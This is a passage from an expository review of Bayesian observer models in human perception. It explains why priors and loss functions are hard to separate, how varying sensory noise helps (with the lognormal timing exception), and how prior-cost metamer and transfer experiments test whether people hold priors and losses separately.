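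The ambiguity also affects studies of how people perceive probabilities. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, the encoding and the prior recovered under squared error do not always match. If people encode the logarithm of the odds, one of the encodings the paper considers, J is 7.7 times as high at a probability of 10 percent as at 50 percent. Away from the ends of the scale, where the small-noise formula applies, assuming a fourth-power loss instead of squared error would multiply the ratio of the recovered prior at these two points by 2.8. Whether the prior and encoding match therefore depends partly on the assumed loss.

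### Whether the fit can choose the exponent

Researchers usually choose between models by comparing how well they fit. Hahn and colleagues tested this approach on 10,000 simulated trials from an observer with squared-error loss and uneven encoding. They fitted the trials under several loss exponents, without assuming a particular shape for the prior or the encoding, and scored each fit on trials they had left out. The scores did not identify the true exponent. When they assumed the posterior mode, the recovered prior was much too low at vertical and horizontal, and when they assumed the fourth or eighth power, it was much too high, as the formula predicts.

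The formula is exact only in the limit of small noise, so a single, moderate noise level sometimes reveals the loss. Hahn and colleagues combined flat and uneven priors with flat and uneven encodings in their larger set of simulations, which used up to 40,000 trials and exponents from 0 to 8. A single noise level was most likely to be enough to reveal the loss when the true exponent was small. The remaining differences between observers are small, and a fit with a flexible prior can account for part of them by adjusting the prior slightly.

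Real data gave a similar result. The orientation experiment with five exposure times had about 2,000 trials at each. When Hahn and colleagues fitted each exposure time separately, the log likelihoods of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5.

If the model were exactly right, a difference of 5 would correspond to odds of about 150 to 1 against the worst exponent. But 5 is close to an upper limit, and it is the difference between the two extremes, so most of the exponents in between are harder to tell apart. It also amounts to only 0.0025 per trial over 2,000 trials, so a small mistake elsewhere in the model, such as the wrong distribution of motor noise, could produce it. One exposure time therefore provides too little evidence to choose a loss, and so too little to choose among the priors that go with each loss.

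The shift caused by the loss is small compared with the scatter of the reports. In the example, the posterior mean and mode are 0.37 degrees apart, while the sensory noise is 4 degrees. Experimenters can make the shift larger by imposing a skewed distribution of errors, as Körding and Wolpert did in their aiming task. *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* used skewed noise in a tracking task with 24 people and compared their shifts with the predictions of different losses. People's responses fell between the predictions of absolute and squared error. Three adjustable losses, including a power of the error and an inverted Gaussian, fitted significantly better than either, but did not differ significantly from one another. Several shapes of loss can therefore explain the same shifts, even when the experimenter controls the skew.

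### What the exponent cannot change

If discrimination is equally good everywhere, J and all its powers are constant, so the formula gives the same prior for every exponent. Hahn and colleagues point out that the experimenter can then recover the prior even though the loss may remain unidentifiable.

Approximate equality of J is nearly as useful. In the orientation example, replacing the posterior mode with an eighth-power loss changes the recovered ratio from 0.35 to 8, a factor of about 23. If J differed by only 10 percent between the two orientations, the same change of loss would alter the ratio by a factor of 1.24. An experimenter who mainly wants to recover the prior could therefore choose stimuli for which thresholds hardly change, although recovering the loss requires thresholds that vary.

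Some comparisons between stimuli hold for every exponent, even when J is uneven. Multiplying a prior by a power of J changes its value at two stimuli by the same factor if J is the same at both. If someone resolves lines tilted 45 degrees to the left and to the right equally well, a recovered prior that favors left tilts will favor them whatever the exponent. The comparison between vertical and oblique lines can depend on the exponent, because J differs between them.

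Acerbi and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring errors on the internal scale where sensory noise is constant. J is uniform on that scale, so the loss exponent has almost no effect on the recovered prior when noise is small. But this works only if people's losses are symmetric on the internal scale. When the stimulus is orientation, every Lp loss on the internal scale would act like absolute error in degrees, because the estimate would be close to the posterior median. If the person minimizes squared error in degrees instead, the recovered prior would be wrong by the same factor as in the table's row for absolute error.

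### Falling short of a target

Lp losses also treat overshooting and undershooting alike. Hahn and colleagues leave asymmetric losses to future work, but Niehues and colleagues reanalysed movement data and found that such losses fitted best in every dataset. Straub and colleagues simulated an asymmetric loss that multiplies the squared error by 2 × (1 − α) when the response goes too far and by 2α when it falls short. With α = 0.5 this is ordinary squared error. Their example used α = 0.29, which makes the loss for an overshoot about 2.4 times the loss for an undershoot of the same size.

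The simulated responses fell short of the targets, as they also would if the person expected near targets. In the logarithmic model that Straub and colleagues use, a dislike of overshooting and a low prior mean can produce exactly the same reports. Doubling both the target and the response multiplies the loss by four, whatever the distance, so a dislike of overshooting shortens every intended response by the same proportion. The best response is

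h × μ^(1−w) × m^w

This is the formula for effort with h, which depends on α and the amounts of noise, in place of the weight on accuracy.

The simulated person had a prior mean of 4.47 and relied more on the prior than on the measurement (w = 0.37). For the best response at their noise levels, h is about 9 percent smaller with α = 0.29 than with α = 0.5. Lowering the prior mean to about 3.84 has the same effect, so a person with that lower mean and an ordinary squared-error loss would give the same distribution of responses at every target distance.

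Straub and colleagues represent the experimenter's knowledge as a posterior distribution over the person's prior mean μ, loss parameter α and noise, given the data. Plotted against each other, the plausible values of μ and α form a long, narrow ridge, which is what they mean by a strong correlation. The true pair, μ = 4.47 and α = 0.29, lies on the ridge, and so does the pair μ = 3.84 and α = 0.5. Along the ridge, a lower prior mean goes with a weaker dislike of overshooting. More trials at the same noise level would make the ridge narrower but not shorter. Its ends depend on the ranges the researchers allow in advance, here 0.1 to 0.9 for α and 0.1 to 5 for μ.

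Their simulations of 100 datasets for each type of loss show how the ambiguity hurts inference. The true prior means were spread evenly from 2 to 5, so always guessing 3.5 would give a mean squared error of 0.75.

| Loss used by the simulated person | Mean squared error of the recovered prior mean |
|---|---|
| Squared error, known to the experimenter | 0.10 |
| Squared error with unknown asymmetry | 0.34 |
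| Squared error with an unknown effort cost | 0.77 |

When the effort cost was unknown, estimates of the prior mean from the data were no better than a fixed guess. The asymmetry, α, was also hard to recover, with a typical error of 0.18 compared with 0.23 from always guessing 0.5.

When Straub and colleagues fixed α at its true value, they recovered the prior mean more accurately, and fixing the prior mean likewise improved their estimates of α. The accuracy of the other parameters did not change. Fixing one value selects a single point along the ridge, so the other value can then be estimated from the data. But the experimenter cannot tell from the data whether the fixed value was right. In the example, someone who assumes ordinary squared error is fixing α at 0.5 and would estimate a prior mean near 3.84. With enough trials, the margin of error around that estimate would become very small,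 even though the true mean is 4.47.

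## Varying the sensory noise to separate prior from loss

In Straub and colleagues' simulations, the ridge of equally plausible priors and losses arose because the person had the same sensory noise on every trial. Experimenters can change that noise by lowering the contrast of an image, showing it for less time, or making people wait before they answer. Straub and colleagues reason that this should help because noisier senses give the prior more influence on the posterior, whereas the loss only determines which answer the person picks from the posterior. A wrong pair of prior and loss that fits the reports at one noise level should therefore fail at another. Wei and Hahn had proposed the same remedy in 2024. How well it works depends on which part of the loss is unknown.

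### Separating effort from expectation

Straub and colleagues tried the remedy on a simulated person who dislikes effort. In their logarithmic model, the best response is proportional to

q × μ^(1−w) × m^w

where q is the weight on accuracy, μ the prior mean and w the weight on the measurement. The simulated person had q = 0.9, μ = 1.5 and a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale. On half the trials the sensory noise was 0.1, which makes w = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. On the other half it was 0.2, which makes w = 0.04/0.08 = 0.5.

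Effort has to be part of the explanation for the 10 percent shortfall. Without it, the shortfall would have to come from a lower prior mean, and no single prior mean fits both sets of trials. On the clearer trials μ is raised only to the power 0.2, so it would have to be multiplied by 0.9^5, which lowers it to 0.89. On the noisier trials the power is 0.5, so multiplying μ by 0.9^2, which lowers it to 1.22, would be enough.

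Straub and colleagues recovered both the prior mean and the effort cost with good precision from 45 trials at each noise level. With 90 trials at only one of the levels, both estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated. The method works with so few trials because the effort cost shortens every response by the same proportion at any noise level, while the prior affects responses less as sensory noise decreases.

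### Why the exponent is harder

The exponent of an Lp loss has no such constant effect. It affects the bias only because the posterior has some width, and that width shrinks along with the pull of the prior as the noise decreases. Both terms of the bias formula for small noise are proportional to the variance of the sensory noise, so doubling the noise's standard deviation quadruples them. If two observers with different exponents have the same bias at one small noise level, the formula therefore gives them the same bias at every other small noise level. The intuition about the posterior is correct, but to this order of approximation, varying the noise does not separate the prior from the exponent.

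The largest of the remaining terms, which the formula leaves out, grow with the fourth power of the noise. Suppose two observers differ by 0.05 degrees when the sensory noise is 4 degrees. If their reports scatter by about 4 degrees, an experimenter would need about 25,600 trials for that difference to equal two standard errors. Doubling the noise to 8 degrees makes the difference 16 times as large, or 0.8 degrees, but only doubles the scatter, so 400 trials are enough.

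Noisy trials alone are still a poor design, because a small change to a flexible prior can compensate for a wrong exponent. Clear trials prevent this by determining which prior must go with each exponent. The noisy trials then show which of these pairs also predicts the biases under high noise. Two noise levels are therefore more useful when they are far apart.

### The two-level theorem

Hahn and colleagues proved that these small differences are almost always enough in principle. Their theorem supposes that the experimenter knows the full distribution of reports for every stimulus at two levels of sensory noise. It holds under these assumptions:

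- The stimulus lies on a circle or in a bounded interval. The prior and the slope of the encoding are smooth (five times continuously differentiable) and never zero.
- The observer is Bayesian and minimizes an Lp loss. The possible exponents form a finite list of values such as 0 (the posterior mode), 1, 2, 4 and 6.
- The noise is Gaussian on the scale of the encoding. It is small at both levels and larger at one than at the other.
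- The prior, the loss and the shape of the encoding are the same at both levels.

If the noise is small enough, the reports then determine the exponent exactly. They also determine the prior and the encoding, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the larger noise level. The experimenter needs to know that a shorter exposure adds noise, but not how much, and doesn't have to assume a Gaussian prior or any other particular shape.

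The theorem has exceptions, which are observers whose prior and encoding together satisfy a particular differential equation, but they form a set of volume zero. To define volume, Hahn and colleagues treat the logarithm of the prior and the logarithm of the encoding's slope as two independent random smooth curves. The probability of drawing an exception is then zero. Similarly, a point chosen at random in a square has zero probability of falling exactly on a given diagonal, although the diagonal contains infinitely many points.

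The zero-volume argument offers limited reassurance, because real priors and encodings may not be independent. Under efficient coding, for example, the encoding depends on the prior. This dependence does not by itself make an observer an exception, but the zero-volume argument cannot rule that out, so a researcher has to check the model in question. An observer very close to an exception is identifiable with unlimited data, but may need far more trials than any laboratory can collect.

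### How many levels, how many trials

To test the fits with realistic amounts of data, Hahn and colleagues first simulated observers with random smooth priors and encodings. Each observer had four noise levels, taken from the orientation experiment that varied exposure time. With 10,000 trials in total, the fits recovered the encoding, the prior and the loss exponent, including in examples where the loss was the absolute error, the squared error or the fourth power of the error.

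They then compared designs by simulating observers with a flat or periodic prior, a flat or periodic encoding, and an exponent of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They divided a total of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 40,000 trials among one, two or four noise levels. They fitted each data set under every exponent and scored the fits on held-out trials.

Two noise levels worked better than one, especially when they were a high level and a low one. With four levels, the scores generally picked out the true exponent or one close to it. Results varied considerably between simulated data sets, but using four noise levels instead of one may help more than doubling the number of trials. An experimenter who can collect only a few thousand reports is therefore better off spreading them over several noise levels than collecting them all at one.

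An experimenter can also add noise to the stimulus itself, for example by showing many small patches whose orientations vary around an average and asking for that average. In theory, adding a condition of this kind to one without stimulus noise also makes most models identifiable, provided that people resolve some stimuli better than others. In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, adding stimulus noise was generally less effective than changing the sensory noise. Stimulus noise weakens the parts of the bias that are most informative about the loss, and also widens the scatter of the reports.

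### The orientation data again

Data from a single exposure time in the orientation experiment had revealed little about the loss, because the log likelihoods of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5. Hahn and colleagues also fitted all ten pairs of exposure times, again with 2,000 trials in total. When the two exposures gave people very different amounts of information, the gap in log likelihood could exceed 20. If everything else in the model were right, a gap of 20 would mean odds of almost 500 million to 1 in favor of the best exponent over the worst.

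The fit to all 9,936 trials clearly favored a high exponent, such as 8. The recovered prior was close to flat.

The choice of exponent greatly affects the inferred prior. With the encoding from the earlier example, a researcher who assumed squared error could have reported that people expect oblique lines eight times as often as vertical ones, even though their prior is flat.

The flat prior is more believable because it matches the experiment, in which all orientations were equally common, even though the fit did not use that fact. Hahn and colleagues suggest that people's priors adapt quickly to the stimuli in an experiment, while their encoding still reflects the orientations they have seen over a lifetime.

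The exponent is harder to take literally. With p = 8, doubling an error makes it 256 times as bad, which would be a strange way to weigh errors when copying the tilt of a patch. The high exponent may partly make up for something missing from the model, possibly the shape of the noise at the shortest exposures, since Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that large neural noise may not act like Gaussian noise. The data count against squared error within the family of Bayesian observers with Lp losses, but they don't show that people actually penalize errors by their eighth power.

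### An exception that matters

One exception to the theorem is among the most common models in the field. It combines Weber's law, under which the discrimination threshold grows in proportion to the stimulus, with a lognormal prior, which is Gaussian on a logarithmic scale. Researchers use it for durations, distances and numbers of objects.

Let m now stand for the logarithm of the measured duration. Its noise has the variance σ², and the logarithm of the duration has a Gaussian prior with mean μ and variance v₀. As in the Gaussian case, the posterior on this scale is Gaussian too, with

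mean M = w × m + (1 − w) × μ

variance v = (1 − w) × v₀

where w = v₀ / (v₀ + σ²). An observer with an Lp loss in milliseconds gives an answer a whose logarithm is

ln a = M + (p − 1) × v/2

For absolute error this is the posterior median, and for squared error it is the well-known mean of a lognormal distribution. To see why it holds for the other exponents, write each possible duration as s = a × e^z. The size of the error is then

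|a − s| = a × e^(z/2) × 2|sinh(z/2)|

The best answer balances overestimates against underestimates, with each weighted by the size of its error to the power p − 1. The sinh part of this weight is the same for z and −z, so it weights both sides equally. The other part is e^((p−1)z/2), and multiplying a Gaussian by it moves the center by (p − 1) × v/2 without changing the width. The two sides balance when the moved center is at z = 0, which gives the formula. The posterior mode also fits the formula, with p = −1.

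Inserting M and v leads to

ln a = w × m + (1 − w) × [μ + (p − 1) × v₀/2]

The sensory noise σ affects only w, which is outside the square brackets. The exponent and the prior mean μ appear only inside them. Changing the exponent from 1 to p therefore has the same effect at every noise level as moving μ by (p − 1) × v₀/2, so no number of noise levels can separate the exponent from the prior mean.

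For a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, v₀ is 0.04. These five observers then give the same answer to every measurement:

| Loss | p in the formula | Median of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mode | −1 | 850 ms |
| Absolute error | 1 | 816 ms |
| Squared error | 2 | 800 ms |
| Fourth power | 4 | 769 ms |
| Eighth power | 8 | 710 ms |

On the log scale, all five are pulled toward 816 ms. The experimenter can measure this value and the width of the prior, but cannot tell how much of the 816 ms comes from the observer's expectation and how much from the loss function.

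If the prior is narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale, the medians for absolute error and for the eighth power are 804 and 776 ms, compared with 800 ms for squared error. These differences are small enough for a researcher who wants to know only roughly which durations a person expects, but the loss remains unknown whether the prior is narrow or wide.

The exception also limits what the simulation with effort showed. The simulation's model has a lognormal prior and noise that follows Weber's law. Two noise levels could separate effort from the prior mean because Straub and colleagues had fixed the accuracy part of the loss as squared error. If the exponent in that part of the loss had also been unknown, the prior mean would have remained uncertain.

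### Timing data and a proposed cure

The exception applies to timing experiments. Remington, Parks and Jazayeri (2018), in *Late Bayesian inference in mental transformations*, showed 11 people two flashes, between 600 and 1,000 ms apart, and asked them to press a key after the same interval had passed again. Participants received feedback after each trial. As in other timing experiments, their responses were biased toward the middle of the range.

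Hahn and colleagues fitted data from this experiment and recovered a single-peaked prior resembling a lognormal. Every loss function fitted these data equally well, even when the researchers assumed Weber's law in advance. Because the data came from one noise level, they then simulated the same task with four noise levels, Weber's law and a lognormal prior. The loss was still unidentifiable, as the algebra implies.

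The original experiment had something close to a second noise level, in a condition where people had to produce an interval 50 percent longer than the one they had seen. Remington and colleagues found that the extra mental step biased responses more toward the mean, and in their model the median noise before the inference rose from 11 to 17 percent. But if people's priors are lognormal, comparing the two conditions would not reveal the loss either.

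Since more noise levels cannot help, Hahn and colleagues propose changing the prior. If people practiced with a different distribution of durations and adopted it as their prior, it would almost certainly not satisfy the differential equation. The researchers simulated an observer who has learned a distribution with two peaks and reports the posterior mode. The fit identified the correct loss and recovered the prior with four noise levels but did neither with one, so the method requires both a new prior and more than one noise level.

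An example shows how a second peak helps. Suppose one observer minimizes absolute error and expects durations to cluster around 623 or 1,027 ms with equal probability. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale. By the formula for exchanging exponents, the matching observer, who minimizes squared error, expects clusters around 620 and 1,022 ms and gives the shorter one a probability of 56 percent. Both observers then measure a duration of 841 ms.

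| Sensory noise | Answer with absolute error | Answer with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 869 ms | 865 ms |
| 15 percent | 918 ms | 866 ms |

At low noise the measurement leaves little doubt about the duration, and the median and mean of the posterior are 4 ms apart. At high noise the duration could belong to either cluster, so the posterior has two humps. The median lies inside the larger hump, while the mean lies between the two. An experimenter who tests both conditions can easily see the difference.

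This solution has been tested only in simulations so far, and it may not work with people. In their 2012 timing experiment, Acerbi and colleagues trained two groups on distributions with two peaks. For one group, waits of 600 and 975 ms each occurred on a third of trials, and four waits in between shared the remaining third. For the other group, the common waits lay at the two ends of a wider range, from 450 to 1,125 ms. Both groups received feedback about their errors, but neither gave strong evidence of having learned the two peaks. The first group's answers drifted toward the middle, and the second group's were compatible with either a flat prior or a slightly two-peaked one. Poor discrimination probably does not explain this, because the peaks were on average at least four standard deviations of sensory noise apart.

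A simpler distribution might be enough, since in theory almost any prior that isn't lognormal would work. In the same series of experiments, people did learn a clearly lopsided prior when the wait was 675 ms on 7 out of 12 trials and one of five other waits, equally often, on the rest. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a prior differs enough from a lognormal to reveal the loss in a realistic number of trials.

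### Where the remedy stops

The theorem covers losses that depend only on the size of the error. If errors also matter more at some stimulus values than at others, the effect on behavior can be exactly the same as that of a different prior, and varying the noise cannot separate the two. Experimenters therefore have to control the stakes or assume that they are the same for every stimulus value. *Bayesian estimation yields anti-Weber variability* describes two preregistered experiments in which people estimated numbers of objects while the researchers varied both how often large numbers occurred and how much reward they brought. Even with this control, any importance that people themselves attach to particular numbers remains unknown.

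The theorem also doesn't cover asymmetric losses, but they look easier to handle. A person who dislikes overshooting aims short by an amount that grows roughly with the standard deviation of their uncertainty, whereas the bias from a smooth prior grows with the variance of the sensory noise. When the noise is small, doubling its standard deviation at most doubles the first effect but quadruples the second, so testing at several noise levels should separate them. However, no theorem yet covers the case where the asymmetry, the exponent and the shape of the prior are all unknown.

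The loss may also change shape as errors get larger. Hahn and colleagues note that any smooth symmetric loss is close to an Lp loss when noise is small, but not necessarily when it is large. An observer whose loss levels off for large errors could appear to minimize squared error on clear trials and a loss with a lower exponent on noisy trials. This complicates a method that relies on comparing the two. In simulations, however, the analysis still worked on data from the leveling-off losses that Acerbi and colleagues had used in 2014.

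The theory also doesn't give a number for how small the noise has to be. Hahn and colleagues recommend running a recovery test on simulated data from the planned experiment.

Changing the noise can also change the shape of the encoding, for example if low contrast hurts precision more for some stimuli than for others. The orientation data gave little sign of this for exposure time, since the five recovered encodings looked alike. Contrast is less safe, because in the speed experiment of Sotiropoulos and colleagues, no single prior could explain how the effect of contrast varied with speed. Simulations by Hahn and colleagues suggest that recovery may still be possible when the encoding differs between noise levels, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

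In many experiments, participants only judge which of two stimuli looks larger. Hahn and colleagues extended the theory to such tasks by assuming that people estimate the test stimulus and then compare it with a reference. Two noise levels are again enough if the reference is nearly noiseless, but three are needed if it is noisy. Preliminary simulations suggest that two-choice tasks require more trials. This is plausible because a choice between two answers carries less information than a position on a scale.

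All these results assume a Bayesian observer who knows how noisy each condition is. A person who treats a blurred image as if it were clear will rely on the prior too little in that condition, and this error may show up in the fitted loss. Researchers can check whether data simulated from the fitted model have the same biases and variability as the real reports. Straub and colleagues add that the experimenter must have reason to believe that the prior or the loss stays fixed while the noise changes. If someone stops trying when the image becomes too faint, their loss has changed between conditions, and comparing those conditions will give wrong estimates of both the prior and the loss.

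## Testing whether people hold priors and losses separately

Varying the noise can recover an observer's prior and loss only if the observer has them. People might instead learn by trial and error which answer works best for each signal. With practice, someone in the timing task could learn to hold the button for 720 ms whenever the wait feels like 740 ms, without any belief about which waits are common or how bad a 50 ms error is. Such a person has only a policy, a rule that gives an answer for every signal.

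A good fit cannot show that people hold priors and losses separately. In 2009, Maloney and Mamassian showed that a learner who builds a separate look-up table for each combination of prior and noise will also appear to weight the two optimally. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) describe and test this argument in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*. Fitting an observer model to such a learner would produce a prior and a loss, but they would only summarize the look-up tables.

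Testing people at two noise levels doesn't show whether they hold priors and losses separately if they get feedback at both levels. People who only learn which response to give to each measurement will then learn one table of responses for each noise level. Both tables suit the same distribution of stimuli, so fitting a model to their responses gives a common prior that they don't hold. They should differ from people who do hold priors and losses separately when the experiment changes, because only the table learners have to learn a new rule from scratch.

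### Two pairs with the same best policy

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, designed a test around such a change. In color vision, metamers are different mixtures of light that look the same. Prior–cost metamers are different pairs of prior and loss that have the same best policy, and they exist because a change in the loss can offset a change in the prior. The test has four steps:

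1. Find two pairs of prior and loss with the same best policy.
2. Train people on the first pair until their answers settle.
3. Switch to the second pair without telling them.
4. Check whether their answers change for a while and then return to the old policy.

The earlier task of judging an object's distance from a center line, with sensory noise of 5 cm, provides an example. In the first pair, the objects' positions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the penalty is the squared error multiplied by exp(0.1 s), so equal errors carry a larger penalty farther to the right. In the second pair, the mean is 10 cm to the right, with the same standard deviation, and equal errors carry the same penalty everywhere. For a measurement m, the best answer in both pairs is 0.8 × m + 2.

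People who have learned only the policy have no reason to change it after the switch, because the same answers are still best. People who hold a prior and a loss separately now have outdated versions of both. Together these still produce the best answers, but feedback may correct one faster than the other.

| What the person has learned since the switch | Prior mean | Extra weight on errors to the right | Answer | Shift |
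|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 cm | exp(0.1 s) | 0.8 × m + 2 | none |
| The new prior only | 10 cm | exp(0.1 s) | 0.8 × m + 4 | 2 cm right |
| The new loss only | 0 cm | none | 0.8 × m | 2 cm left |
| Half of each | 5 cm | exp(0.05 s) | 0.8 × m + 2 | none |
| Both | 10 cm | none | 0.8 × m + 2 | none |

The temporary shift is evidence that the person holds the prior and the loss separately, and its direction indicates which one they learned first. The experimenter can construct the pairs without knowing the sensory noise, because this exchange between prior and loss works at any noise level.

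The two pairs have to differ a lot. In the example, answers to the same stimulus scatter by 4 cm, so a shift of 2 cm equals two standard errors after 16 trials. If the prior moved by only 2 cm, with a matching change in the loss, the largest shift would be 0.4 cm, which would take 400 trials to equal two standard errors. By then the person might have finished learning. The average penalty also has to stay the same, or a sudden change in the score could reveal the switch. To keep it the same, the experimenter would multiply the second loss by about 1.65, which doesn't affect the best answer.

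### Interval timing and visuomotor rotation

Sohn and Jazayeri applied the test to interval timing and visuomotor rotation, two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian models. In visuomotor rotation, a cursor moves at an angle to the person's hand, and the person has to compensate by aiming to one side.

The timing results supported the Bayesian account, in which people learn a prior and a loss and combine them, but the rotation results did not. The same kind of model can therefore describe behavior in both tasks, even though it is a plausible account of learning only in the timing task.

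This makes it more reasonable to interpret a prior fitted to timing data as something people have learned. It doesn't show which prior they learned, and timing models fitted to one condition remain ambiguous. For rotation, a fitted prior may only summarize a learned movement rule. That would make sense if people mostly correct part of their last error on the next movement, which adjusts the aim directly and needs no stored distribution.

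But a person who holds the prior and the loss separately can also show no shift. In the table, someone who has learned half of the new prior and half of the new loss gives the same answers as before, and the same holds for any other fraction, as long as it is equal for both. The rotation result is therefore weaker evidence against separate priors and losses than the timing result is for them.

### Could a learned rule produce the same shift?

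A person who has only a policy might also answer differently after the switch, for several reasons. One is that some stimuli are unfamiliar. In the example, about 2 percent of measurements lie more than 22 cm to the right before the switch, and about 14 percent do afterwards. Someone with little practice in that region could make mistakes there at first and then improve. Experimenters can reduce this problem by comparing only answers to stimuli that were common both before and after the switch.

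People may also notice that something has changed and start experimenting. This would make their answers more variable but should not shift them consistently in one direction. Switching back provides a further check. If people learn the new prior before the new loss, their answers should shift right when the experiment goes from the first pair to the second, and left when it goes back. General confusion would not cause this reversal.

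A lasting shift has a different explanation. Some people may learn partly from points and partly from the error itself. With the first pair, the best policy overshoots to the right by 2 cm on average, because errors on the right lose so many points. People who dislike seeing a consistent overshoot will aim further left than the points justify. After the switch, the best policy has no average error, so they will drift to the right and stay there. The two pairs were never metamers for these people, because their own loss differed from the one the experimenter imposed. Whether people return to the old policy is therefore as important as whether they shift at first.

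A shift with all the right features shows that people's learning has at least two components that change at different speeds, one responding to how often stimuli occur and another to the penalties for errors. It doesn't prove that people apply Bayes' rule.

### Combining old knowledge with new conditions

Maloney and Mamassian proposed testing people on a combination of prior, noise and loss that they have never practiced. A person with a stored prior should be able to combine it at once with a new loss or a new level of noise. Someone who relies on a look-up table needs practice with feedback first, because the table has no entry for the new combination. Researchers call immediate success Bayesian transfer.

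Transfer is one of the main practical advantages of storing the parts separately. With 10 priors and 10 noise levels, a person who stores them separately must learn 20 things, while a person who relies on tables must practice 100 combinations.

Sato and Körding found transfer in a simple task in 2014. As Kiryakova and colleagues describe the experiment, participants first practiced locating targets from either a narrow or a wide distribution, using both a reliable and an unreliable cue. After 400 trials the distribution switched to the other width, and for 200 trials participants saw only one of the two cues. The other cue then returned without feedback, so participants could not learn a new weight for it by trial and error. They immediately weighted it differently than they had before the switch, although they had never used it with the new distribution.

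### The hidden octopus

Kiryakova and colleagues tried a harder version, in which people had to learn two priors at once. Participants placed a net where they thought an octopus was hiding. A white octopus and a black one hid in separate ranges on opposite sides of the screen, one narrow and one wide. Eight dots, described as tentacles, were scattered around the true position with a standard deviation of 0.6, 3 or 6 percent of the screen's width. After each answer, a red dot showed where the octopus had been.

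The researchers measured how much weight people gave to the center of the dots rather than to the prior. The ideal weight follows the formula for the Gaussian case, with the variance of the sensory noise replaced by the variance of the eight dots' average, which is one eighth of the variance of a single dot. For the wide prior, which had a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the screen, the ideal weights are 0.99, 0.85 and 0.58 for the three dot spreads.

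In the first experiment, 26 people completed five blocks of 300 trials. The high spread appeared only in the last two blocks. A person with stored priors should have trusted these dots less than the medium ones from the start. The average weight was lower, but not significantly (p = 0.103). It also didn't fall with further practice, although it should have if people were slowly building a new table.

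The second experiment, with 12 new people, differed only in its instructions, which mentioned that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved around quite a bit. This time people gave the high spread significantly less weight than the medium one (p = 0.034), and the weight again did not change with practice. A direct comparison of the two experiments confirmed that the instructions made a difference.

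In a third experiment, another 12 people saw all three spreads from the start, without the extra hint. By the fourth block they had practiced with the high spread for three blocks, yet their weights were close to those of people in the first two experiments who had just seen it for the first time. This is weak evidence for transfer, since practice with the specific combination seems to have added little.

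The evidence is limited because participants received feedback on every trial, including trials with the new spread. Kiryakova and colleagues acknowledge that people could have used this feedback to learn the new combinations directly, and conclude that their results do not clearly distinguish the two accounts.

### Knowing a prior and failing to use it

In all three experiments, people relied on the dots far more than they should have when the spread was medium or high. Some trials showed no dots, so people had to guess from experience. In the first experiment, these guesses suggest that people had learned the priors. The guesses centered almost exactly on the true means, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.5 percent of the screen, close to the true values of 1.3 and 2.5.

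These guesses suggest that people knew more about the octopuses than they used when dots were present. People would have caught the octopus most often by placing the net at the center of its range every time, but they scattered their guesses about as widely as the octopus moved. Treating this scatter as the width of their prior therefore requires an assumption about how they guess.

Because they neglected the priors, participants also caught fewer octopuses than they would have with the ideal weights, particularly when the prior was narrow. The researchers therefore rejected the idea that participants had saved effort where doing so barely affected their score.

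People may have misjudged how reliable the dots were by considering only their own error in finding the center of the dots and ignoring how far that center was from the octopus. Kiryakova and colleagues measured people's error in finding the center in a control task. A model in which people considered only this error predicted the weights they gave the dots better than the ideal model did, although people relied on the dots even more than this model predicted.

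A Bayesian with this false belief could fail the transfer test. If someone with the wide prior thinks the high spread is no less reliable than the medium one, the right weight for both, given that belief, is 0.85. This person has a separate prior and combines it correctly with the noise they believe in, but looks like someone who has no table entry for the new dots. Believing that the octopuses might change their habits would also reduce the effect of the prior. Experimenters therefore need to measure separately what people believe about the new noise before interpreting a failure to transfer.

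The wording of a task can affect this belief. In 2016, Bejjanki, Knill and Aslin used the same priors and spreads but described the dots as other people's guesses about the location of a bucket. They found weights closer to the ideal. Kiryakova and colleagues suggest that people may trust the dots less when they are described as other people's guesses than when they are described as an animal's tentacles.

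A flexible rule could also pass the test. Suppose a person has learned the ideal weights for the low and medium spreads, 0.99 and 0.85, and continues the trend in a straight line. Their weight for the high spread would be 0.67, lower than for the medium spread from the first trial. The ideal weight is 0.58, so distinguishing this rule from ideal weighting requires measuring the size of the drop, and people's weights in the octopus task were too far from the ideal for that comparison to help. The 2014 result could have a similar explanation, because people who had learned to trust one cue less could have applied the same adjustment to the other.

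Besides holding separate parts or a look-up table, a person could store a prior without using Bayes' rule. Laquitaine and Gardner (2018) developed a model in which people follow either the prior or the senses on each trial instead of averaging them, and it explained their data better than standard Bayesian models. Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2018) studied how people adapt when one of two categories becomes more common. People seemed to track the frequency of each category, giving recent trials more weight. A model that only moved the boundary between the categories after each mistake was not the best fit for any participant.

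### Priors that depend on the response

If a prior is a belief about the world, a person should still be able to use it when responding in a different way. *Previous Motor Actions Outweigh Sensory Information in Sensorimotor Statistical Learning* (2021) found almost no transfer between modes of response. Participants guessed a location from noisy visual hints and changed their mode of response after the tenth trial. Their earlier guesses influenced every later guess except the one on trial 11, when they ignored what they had learned and relied heavily on the new hint, as they had on trial 1.

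A rule tied to a particular movement would produce this result. Participants had also relied on their own previous guesses more than on the hints they had seen, which makes it less likely that they were storing a distribution of locations. But some of them may have thought that the new response mode started a new problem, in which case a Bayesian would also discard the old prior.

Movement plays a similar role in timing experiments. In *Body-part specificity for learning of multiple prior distributions in human coincidence timing* (2024), eight people pressed a button in time with an expected flash, using the index finger for one range of durations and the middle finger for another. During the first 160 trials, their average responses did not differ between the two ranges. The responses separated only with more practice, so using a different finger for each range did not immediately produce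 two priors.

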